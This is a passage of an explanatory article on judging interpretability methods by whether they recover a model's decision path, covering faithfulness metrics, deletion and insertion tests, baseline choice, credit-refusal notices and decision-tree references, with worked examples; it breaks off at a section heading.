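# Judging explanations by whether they recover a model's decision path

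## What a decision path is and what it means to recover one

Interpretability research, or explainable AI, studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. A model takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a refusal. People choose a neural network's design and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, and no one can tell why the network refused a particular loan by reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore developed many methods for explaining individual outputs, and they also study how to tell good explanations from bad ones.

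A model's decision path consists of the steps it takes to get from a particular input to its output, described at a stated level. Path recovery is the degree to which an explanation identifies those steps, and not only the inputs that matter or the output that results. Most tests in use check whether an explanation accounts for the output, which is easier than checking whether it identifies the steps.

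### Two loan models with the same answers

Suppose a bank has two models that both approve applicants who earn at least 30,000 a year and owe less than 10,000, and refuse everyone else. Model A checks income first, and checks debt only if the income is high enough. Model B does the same in reverse order.

| Earns at least 30,000 | Owes less than 10,000 | Answer of both models | Tests that model A runs | Tests that model B runs |
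|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approve | income, then debt | debt, then income |
| yes | no | refuse | income, then debt | debt |
| no | yes | refuse | income | debt, then income |
| no | no | refuse | income | debt |

The two models agree on every possible applicant, so they have the same accuracy on any test set. But for someone who earns 25,000 and owes 15,000, "refused because of low income" correctly explains model A's decision and not model B's, which was reached without using income. This difference can also matter in practice. If the debt field is blank, model A still handles low earners as before, while model B cannot complete its first step for any applicant.

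Cognitive scientists faced this problem earlier. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. The loan models are only weakly equivalent.

The same can be true of trained networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two networks may behave identically even though one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports internal differences between language models that behave almost identically, but its evidence on what those differences do is more limited. The experimenters altered one signal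 at one answer position and in two layers, which showed that the signal can influence choices but not that it is the mechanism behind them.

### The working vocabulary

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as the information that the model provides to the user. A common kind is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. For the loan models, that would be one number for income and one for debt. An attribution indicates which inputs matter, but it cannot record what the model did with them or in what order.

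Methods also differ in what they have access to. Black-box methods see only inputs and outputs. White-box methods also read the model's internal signals or weights. In a neural network those signals are its activations, the numbers that its units produce while it processes a particular input. An ablation replaces an activation with zero, with an average, or with the value it takes on another input, and then lets the rest of the computation run. If M measures the behaviour of interest, the effect of ablating a set of components S on input x is

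effect(S, x) = M(output on x) − M(output on x with S replaced).

Researchers use such effects to look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour.

A black-box method cannot distinguish models A and B, because both return the same answer to every query. White-box access helps, but only if the experimenter looks at more than the final output. Suppose the experimenter forces the result of the income test, the debt test, or both inside each model. Each model still approves exactly when both results are "pass", so these interventions never make their outputs differ. The models differ in which tests they run. For the applicant who fails both tests, forcing the debt result to "pass" in model B triggers an income test that would not otherwise have run, while model A never runs the debt test and so has no debt result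 to force. An output-based score, meaning any score that depends only on how the output changes or survives, is therefore the same for both models even when the intervention is internal.

### Three quantities that go by the name of accuracy

The literature uses "accuracy", or words close to it, for three measurements. None of them is path recovery.

Task accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct. It concerns the model alone, and no explanation enters into it.

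A different metric measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's output or can be used to change it. If the explanation can itself make predictions, as a small decision tree can, researchers count how often its predictions match the model's. Subhash and colleagues write this as a loss summed over inputs, where each term compares the model's output with the output that the explanation implies. For attributions, researchers usually alter the features that the explanation ranks highly and record what happens to the output. The same review describes faithfulness as the capacity to capture the model's true decision-making process, but the formulas it collects measure only how closely an explanation approximates the model's output or how that output responds to perturbation.

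Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer an exact version. Their measure of consistency for an input x is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction:

consistency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) ], with x′ drawn from the inputs whose explanation is the same as that of x.

A companion measure, sufficiency, draws x′ from all inputs to which the explanation applies, including those for which the method would not have produced that explanation. For a decision tree, the explanation of a prediction is the list of conditions on the route from the root to a leaf, and the two measures are equal. If model A is used to explain model B, consistency and sufficiency are both 1, the highest possible value, because B gives the same answer to all applicants in any one leaf of A. But the explanation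 gets the steps or their order wrong in all four rows of the table.

Dasgupta and colleagues also call what they measure the internal coherence of an explanation system, which is the better name for it. Both measures depend on which inputs the system receives in use. If an explanation of an animal recogniser ignores marsupials, it may score well in North America and badly in Australia, even though the recogniser takes the same steps on any given photograph in both places.

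The remaining figure is agreement with human annotations. People mark the words or features that they think justify an answer, and the score is how much the explanation overlaps with their marks. A loan officer who considers debt decisive would mark debt for the applicant who fails both tests. An explanation that names debt would then count as correct for both models, although it is true only of model B.

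### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language processing, makes the standard argument against this last measure. It distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. A text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce convincing ones, with no guarantee that they describe the model. The paper's cautionary example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it. If the reason is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a consideration that played no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no reason.

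They rule out human ratings, human-provided labels, and the performance of people who use the explanations as tests of faithfulness. To show why user performance is a poor test, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

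Their reason for excluding human judgement is that people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is a problem for any test of path recovery, because the test needs ground truth, an independently known account of what the model does. The argument is strong for a large network that nobody understands, but it does not apply to the loan models, whose steps anyone can read. A method can therefore be tested on models like these before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

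Jacovi and Goldberg also identified three assumptions beneath the existing tests and set them out for others to dispute. The first, the Model Assumption, holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The loan models are a counterexample. The assumption also implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, so a method that correctly printed each loan tree would be judged unfaithful. The second assumption is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Model A violates it too. It refuses two applicants who each owe 15,000, but it refuses the one who earns 29,900 after one test and the one who earns 30,100 after two. The third assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently. For the applicant who fails both tests, correcting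 only the income or only the debt changes nothing, but correcting both turns the refusal into an approval.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, because explanations simplify, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Path recovery also comes in degrees. An account of model A that lists both tests in the wrong order recovers more of the path than one that lists only debt. Faithfulness is broader than path recovery, because an attribution can correctly identify which inputs matter while leaving out the steps. Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness.

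### The level at which a path is stated

For a decision tree, the natural steps are the splits, the yes-or-no tests on the way to a leaf. The steps in a neural network can be defined in several ways. If the bank trains a network on old loan files, the network's path for an applicant might be a list of components, in which certain units in one layer feed certain units in the next. It might also be a sequence of intermediate concepts, such as an estimate of the applicant's spare income followed by a comparison with the repayments. If the model can write, its stated reasoning is another candidate for the path.

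At the lowest level, a model's decision path is always visible. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that every network has a "straightforward explanation", the full trace of its arithmetic on the input, and that this trace amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. But the trace is long and gives little insight, so it is useless to almost everyone. The claims worth testing are about coarser descriptions, which can be wrong.

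In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level) and its physical realisation (the implementational level). Researchers who compare networks without stating the level can reach conflicting conclusions. For example, earlier studies disagreed on whether networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round as hours do on a clock, all learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels. It finds that the networks' circuits differ but share an algorithm at a more abstract level, so whether two of them work the same way depends on the level at which they are compared.

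Marr's scheme does not fit neural networks perfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The level of description still matters in practice, because it affects how a circuit is checked. Barez and colleagues remark that researchers may describe a circuit for one behaviour in terms of whole modules, learned features or single neurons, and that the checks differ for each. If the circuit is described using a substitute model with more readable parts, researchers must first verify that the substitute matches the original.

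Stated reasoning needs the most care, because asking for it can alter the decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on affordable housing with three language models. When the models were asked for a rationale before answering, between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices under study changed. The rationale was part of a new process, which readers could not identify from the text alone.

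### What a claim about a mechanism has to survive

Even a claim that names its level can rest on too little evidence. In the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about mechanisms must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up across repeated runs and on inputs unlike the training data, and predictive if it specifies what the model will do under conditions nobody has tried yet.

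The running example is translation from English into Spanish. "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't indicate the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a gender, and the model writes *El doctor*, the masculine form. This is a valid translation, and it may reflect either the masculine default of the language or an association between doctors and men. Suppose researchers find a neuron whose activation causes the masculine *el*, and that in the training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron is active for all of them. It can be read as "doctor", in which case the model picks gender by profession and has a bias, or as "male", in which case the neuron represents the person's gender and is no evidence of bias. An ablation would confirm that the neuron matters, but not which reading is correct.

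Lee and colleagues first propose reproducibility as the way to decide whether the neuron stands for "male" or "doctor", but later say that both readings satisfy it and that only their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs can decide. The later position is more convincing. A sentence about a male nurse would test the two readings, because the neuron should be active if it stands for "male" and silent if it stands for "doctor". The answer also determines the repair, since suppressing a "male" neuron to remove bias would damage correct translations about men.

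A shortcut can be available to a model and produce the right outputs without being the model's decision path. For example, in natural language inference, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and popular datasets contain clues that let a model guess the answer from just one of the two sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger showed in 2022 that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use these clues.

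Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards, and none meets all three. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each word, fail every standard. Concept bottleneck models, which make a network decide through human-named concepts, meet the standard for falsifiability but fail on prediction. Probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, meet the standard for reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features, fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Lee and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement rather than a common experiment, but some findings support them. For example, a feature for refusing requests, found with a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

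The predictive standard should also cover a model's internal steps, as the loan models show. Model A, offered as an explanation of model B, correctly predicts B's answer for every applicant, including any nobody has tried, so it would pass a test that checked only answers. It would fail a test that also checked internal steps, because it wrongly predicts that B runs the income test first.

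## Deletion and insertion tests

The most popular tests of a feature attribution change the input and record what happens to the output. Removing the pixels or words that an explanation ranks as important should lower the model's score for its original answer, and keeping only them should preserve that score. Researchers need such tests because attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

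### From a ranking to a curve

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests along with a black-box attribution method for image classifiers, also called RISE. The method hides random parts of a photograph thousands of times and records the classifier's score each time. A pixel's importance is the average score over the trials in which it stayed visible. In one photograph of sheep, the classifier had also reported a cow, and RISE showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep.

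The usual way to grade such maps was to compare them with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly highlighted the road would then lose marks. They wanted a test that depended on the classifier alone, and their deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the explanation.
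2. Record the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the intact image.
3. Set the next batch of top-ranked pixels to zero and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If h₀ is the probability on the intact image and hᵢ the probability after step i of n, the trapezoid rule gives

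area = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ)/2, summed over i = 1, …, n.

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability dropped sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. A large area is good in this test.

The insertion test uses a blurred canvas to reduce the risk that sharp-edged patches will look like objects, as an oval patch on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. The deletion test uses a different filler because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

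On photographs from the standard ImageNet collection and the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, scored 0.122 and 0.694. Grad-CAM, a white-box method, scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE also came first on a second network. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from the same work in which covering about 4% of the pixels, in the order RISE gave, changed the predicted class.

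Petsiuk and colleagues call their tests causal metrics and recommend them for explanations that aim to extract a network's underlying decision process. The term "causal" fits the link between pixels and score, since the experimenter changes the pixels and observes the score, but the tests do not measure the steps in between.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Some explanations only pick out a set of features, known as a rationale, without ranking them. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for rationales in 2020, for models that read text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set them out alongside a third score, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues had proposed in 2019 for numerical attributions. Let s(x) be the model's score for its original answer on input x, and R the chosen set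 of features. Then

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning the chosen features support the answer almost as well as the whole input does, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the answer loses its support when those features are removed. Dasgupta and colleagues use the name "sufficiency" for a different measure. Experimenters can also apply both scores to an attribution by taking its top few features as the chosen set.

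Infidelity tests the numbers themselves. If φ is the list of attributions and I a random change subtracted from the input, then

infidelity(φ) = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ].

The product φ·I is the fall in score that the attribution predicts, the term in square brackets is the fall that occurs, and E is the average over the random changes. Lower infidelity means that the attribution predicts these falls more accurately.

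### A program that skips one of its inputs

A small program shows how these scores relate to the decision path. It takes three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and returns

score = 0.1 + 0.7 max(a, b) + 0.2c.

To find the maximum, the program reads a first and reads b only if a is 0. Suppose all three inputs are 1, so the score is 1.0. The program's path on this input uses a and c but not b. Removing an input means setting it to 0.

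The ranking a, c, b rightly puts the unread input last. Removing a leaves the score at 1.0, because b is still 1. Then removing c lowers it to 0.8, and removing b lowers it to 0.1. The deletion area is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.45)/3 = 0.783. The insertion scores are 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, which also give an area of 0.783. The table gives the results for all six rankings, with comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top two inputs of each.

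| Ranking | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.2 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.2 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| b, a, c | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c, a, b | 0.717 | 0.617 | 0.2 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0.717 | 0.617 | 0.2 | 0 |

The ranking a, c, b gets the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score. The ranking b, c, a, which puts the unread input first, gets the same scores. The rankings a, b, c and b, a, c do better on deletion, but both place the unread b above c, which the program did read.

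Deletion behaves this way because removing a changes the path. Once a is set to 0, the program also reads b, so the rest of the curve describes what the program does on other inputs. That information is useful, but it concerns steps the program did not take on the original input.

A better formula for the area would not distinguish a from b, because the score stays the same when a and b trade values, both are 1 here, and removal treats them alike. Swapping a and b in any ranking therefore leaves every recorded output unchanged, along with any metric computed from those outputs. A second program that reads b first, and a only if b is 0, would produce the same table, even though the ranking that puts its unread input last is b, c, a.

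Infidelity is no better here. Suppose the random change removes one input, chosen with equal probability. Removing a or b leaves the score unchanged, and removing c lowers it by 0.2, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.2) has a perfect infidelity of 0. Yet it gives no credit to a, whose value supplied 0.7 of the score. The attribution (0.7, 0, 0.2) follows the decision path but has an infidelity of 0.163, the same as (0, 0.7, 0.2), which credits b instead of a.

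Some attribution methods ignore the decision path by design. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the axioms that researchers use to compare methods. It requires that models computing the same function receive identical attributions, which also follows from the Model Assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. The axiom suits someone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs, but a method that satisfies it cannot report the decision path.

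It is still useful to measure how a model's output depends on its inputs. Deletion and insertion tests require only queries to the model, not human labels or ground truth, so researchers can run them on thousands of explanations. A bank can learn a good deal about whether an applicant's postcode affects its refusals by altering the postcode. The tests can also expose an explanation that highlights features the model ignores, since removing those features doesn't change the output. Researchers would need to test separately whether the scores predict how well people perform with an explanation.

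### The value that replaces a removed feature

In the three-input program, 0 is an ordinary value and an obvious way to represent a missing input, but photographs have no equivalent value for a missing pixel. Whatever replaces a removed pixel is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine which explanation scores best.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 using 11 baselines. The baselines added random noise, used a single value such as black or the average colour, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, or kept only part of the image's frequency content. The deletion test ranked the methods differently depending on the baseline, and it was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, a different type of network. Insertion rankings changed much less on ResNet50.

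The problem appears even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If removal sets an input to zero, the score falls by that input's value times its weight, so methods that rank inputs by this product, such as RISE, get the best deletion scores. Picard and colleagues also consider a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to an input instead of erasing it. They conclude that with this baseline, the best methods rank inputs by weight alone, largest first.

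Their proof has the direction wrong for deletion. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and both inputs are 1, so the score is 4. Zeroing the first input lowers the score to 1 and zeroing the second lowers it to 3, so deletion favours removing the first input first. Noise that adds 0.5 to an input on average raises the score to 5.5 for the first input and 4.5 for the second, so deletion favours starting with the second. The correct order under noise is therefore smallest weight first. This correction strengthens their main conclusion, because the two baselines now favour opposite rankings for the same model and input.

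The baseline also affects how far an altered image is from the training data. Picard and colleagues measured this by the distance, inside the network, from an altered image to its nearest ordinary neighbour. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. They suggest that insertion rankings look stable because methods score higher the faster they move the image out of this unfamiliar region. If so, the stability reflects how the network responds to unfamiliar images and is poor evidence that the test is sound.

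Scores also depend on a map's shape. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, observe that maps with sharply defined regions do better on deletion, because they make the model's score drop fastest, while maps that spread importance more widely do better on insertion. As their own maps grew finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. They prefer deletion because it starts from the real image and stays near it for longer.

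Every baseline that Picard and colleagues tried had some of these problems. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and the networks confidently assigned particular classes even to images made entirely of filler. A generative model can paint in a realistic replacement, but it may put back what the experimenter wanted to remove. For example, if a classifier identifies huskies by the snow behind them and the generator replaces that snow with more snow, the image still contains the evidence the classifier uses.

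Another group had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get steadier rankings. Picard and colleagues found that this combined score still depended on the baseline. They instead build a baseline for each network by searching for an image that brings the signals entering its last layer as close to zero as possible. This baseline offered a better balance between removing information and staying near the training data, though the search isn't guaranteed to find the best such image. Researchers who ablate signals inside a network must also choose a replacement value.

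Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019. They argued that when a model's score falls on an altered image, nobody can tell whether the fall comes from the missing information or from the image being unlike the training data. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. The altered inputs then resemble the data the new model was trained on.

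Retraining takes compute, and it also means that the result describes a different model. Suppose that a and b always have the same value in the data for the three-input program. If the experimenter removes a everywhere, a new model can use b instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then rate a as unimportant, although the original program reads it every time. ROAR measures the information that a feature carries and the other features lack, which depends largely on the data. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison of criteria because it intervenes on the model, while the criteria they compare query a fixed model.

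Better baselines and retraining both address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. That problem need not arise in the three-input program, where all eight combinations of 0 and 1 can be ordinary inputs, but even then the tests cannot distinguish a from b.

### Searching for the best score

If a high score means a good explanation, one could search directly for the highest-scoring ranking instead of using an attribution method. Zhou and Shah (2022) did this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, and they call a metric solvable when such a search is possible. For a text of L words, they averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately over every cut-off in the ranking, from the top 0 words to the top L. The score they maximized was the difference between the two averages.

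The model classified sentences as positive or negative. The sentences averaged 19 words, too many to test every possible ranking, so a beam search built each ranking one word at a time and kept only the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The search reached 0.720 on the target, against 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and ran slightly faster.

Zhou and Shah found little sign that a ranking tuned to one metric exploits that metric's quirks. The explanations they found by search also did best on a metric the search had not targeted, the share of words that must be removed before the label changes, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. These explanations kept their lead on most scores when the rankings were shuffled with random noise. Zhou and Shah therefore recommend them for practical use and argue that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has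 no reason to use anything else.

They also ran a test with partial ground truth. They gave the sentences random labels and then planted text that matched those labels, so a model could succeed only by using the planted text. They planted a sentence for both labels in some runs and for only one in others. In another variation, they replaced common words, for example using "a" for one label and "the" for the other. Precision is the share of the relevant words that a method ranks at the top. The next table shows it alongside the target score, which comes from the original sentiment model.

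| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Precision, sentence planted for both labels | Precision, sentence planted for one label | Precision, words replaced for both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
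| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Every method beat a random ranking in every column, so the target score separates the methods from noise, but it is much less useful for choosing among them. The plain gradient had the worst target score of any method except the random ranking, yet it found more of the planted words than the beam search did when both labels had a planted sentence. Zhou and Shah attribute such results to a mismatch between the metric and the planted rule. Removing a planted positive sentence does not create a negative one, so the contrast the model relies on never appears in the search.

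They also explain why an explainer can solve the usual metrics but not this test. Researchers grade a model's predictions against labels that the model could not see. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the outputs of a model that the explainer can query, so the explainer can calculate them itself. With planted words, the examiner knows something that the explainer does not. However, the planted words establish only which words the model must use, not how it uses them.

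Zhou and Shah's search uses only the model's outputs, so a procedure with no information about the model's steps can achieve the top score. They do not discuss this further consequence of solvability for path recovery. On the three-input program, the search would choose a, b, c or b, a, c, with a target score of 0.075. The ranking a, c, b would get 0.

### Choosing among criteria that disagree

Several researchers have tried to find out which metric deserves the most trust. In 2022 Chun Sik Chan and colleagues compared metrics by their diagnosticity, meaning how often a metric prefers a faithful explanation to a random one:

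diagnosticity = Pr[ the metric scores a faithful explanation above a random one ].

This requires explanations already known to be faithful, the ground truth the metrics were meant to replace. The three-input program is simple enough that this truth is available. If a, c, b counts as the faithful ranking, insertion scores it above four of the six possible rankings and ties on the other two, so its diagnosticity is 67%. Deletion never scores it above another ranking, so its diagnosticity is 0%. But both figures would be the same if b, c, a counted as faithful, so a high diagnosticity does not show that a metric can detect the path.

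Shanklin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that studying how reliably a metric measures something does not establish that it measures the right thing. They use a constructed example to show how far the criteria can diverge. A model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The example compares three attributions for this score, using the top two inputs as the chosen set for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

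| Attribution | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. The first attribution perfectly matches the drops in score from deleting single inputs, but keeping only its top two inputs gives a score of just 1. The criteria disagree even though adding an input never lowers this model's score.

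Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to each criterion testing a different claim that one might read into an explanation, rather than to measurement error. For example, "these words explain the answer" can mean that the answer depends on the words, or that the words are enough to produce it. They rewrite eight criteria in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Anyone who uses a criterion has to justify these choices from the purpose of the explanation and the rules that govern it.

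The case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing those reasons. It takes the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and divides it among factors such as credit history. Each factor's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the factors could switch from the reference values to the applicant's. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

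One choice in these tests is the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and because applicants need to learn where they fell short. One of the example methods in the official interpretation of the rules also compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

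Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4 but have no effect alone, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payment and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much removing each one lowers the score would fix this case, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because removing only one changes nothing and so neither is counted. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat such factors.

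The official interpretation also requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Taken literally, this is partly a requirement about the decision path. Suppose that a, b and c were adverse marks on a credit file and that the three-input program calculated the case for refusal. A notice that named b would cite a factor the program never considered. But all eight criteria use only the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so as long as they treat a and b alike, they would rate that notice as highly as one that named a. The lender would have to read the program to know which notice was accurate.

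## Decision trees, where the path can be read directly

If the lender's model is a small decision tree, anyone can follow an applicant's route from the root to a leaf and list the splits the tree used. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022), in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, proposed using these routes as ground truth for feature attributions.

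Decision paths have been used to test explanations of ranking models, which score each document for a query so that a search engine can sort its results. To test an explanation of one document's score, the experimenter reads the splits on that document's path, converts them into a reference importance for each feature, and measures how closely the explanation matches the reference. Unlike a deletion score, this comparison can distinguish two models that always give the same outputs. But the experimenter has to choose how to convert the tests on a path into numbers that can be compared with an attribution.

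### Turning a path into importances

One conversion uses the values stored in the tree. Each node holds a predicted value, the average outcome of the training items that reached it, and this value changes as an item moves down the tree. The feature tested at a node receives the change that follows:

importance(j) = Σ (value of the next node − value of this node), summed over the nodes on the path that test feature j.

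Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage took this method from Saabas, who described it in a 2014 blog post. According to the documentation for GitHub's *tree explainer*, the idea goes back to work by Kuz'min and colleagues in 2011. According to the page for Saabas's software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a prediction equals a bias plus one contribution per feature. The bias is the value at the root, and the contributions are the importances. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage call this method the impurity-based reference, but they use predicted values, whereas impurity normally means how mixed the training outcomes at a node are.

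Their other conversion counts how often the path uses a feature:

importance(j) = (splits on the path that test feature j) / (all splits on the path).

They added it because Saabas's method favours features tested deep in the tree. For models with several trees, they average the importances across them.

A very small tree shows how much depends on this choice. It returns 1 if both inputs, x1 and x2, are 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent fair bits, so the average output is 0.25. Suppose both are 1. If the tree splits on x1 first, the expected output goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so x1 gets 0.25 and x2 gets 0.5. If it splits on x2 first, x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.25.

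Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this dependence by averaging a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could become known. The Wells Fargo procedure for credit notices uses the same averaging. With M features, and v(S) for the expected output when only the features in S are known, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i.

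In the example, learning x1 raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so x1 gets the average, 0.375, as does x2. The table adds an item whose inputs are both 0, for which either tree stops after one test, and a conversion based on true impurity, measured here as the fall in the output's variance from one node to the next. *Local MDI+* (2025) describes and extends a method of this kind. Each cell gives the importance of x1, then that of x2.

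| Conversion | Both inputs 1, x1 tested first | Both inputs 1, x2 tested first | Both inputs 0, x1 tested first | Both inputs 0, x2 tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in node value | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25 | −0.25, 0 | 0, −0.25 |
| Frequency of use | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Fall in variance | −0.0625, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.0625 | 0.1875, 0 | 0, 0.1875 |
| Shapley value | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.375 | −0.125, −0.125 | −0.125, −0.125 |

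Like the two loan models, these trees always give the same output, so output-based scores and black-box methods cannot distinguish them. If a black-box explanation ranks x2 above x1 when both inputs are 1, it matches the node-value reference for one tree and reverses it for the other. A poor match with a path reference may therefore occur because the method has access only to outputs, which a better black-box method could not fix.

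The table also shows that knowing the full path does not determine a single correct set of importances. Two people can agree that the tree tested x1 and then x2 but disagree about whether x1 deserves less credit than x2, equal credit or negative credit. Each conversion also loses information about the path. Frequency ignores the order of the tests, and Shapley values credit x2 on an item for which the tree never tested it.

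### Which conversion to prefer

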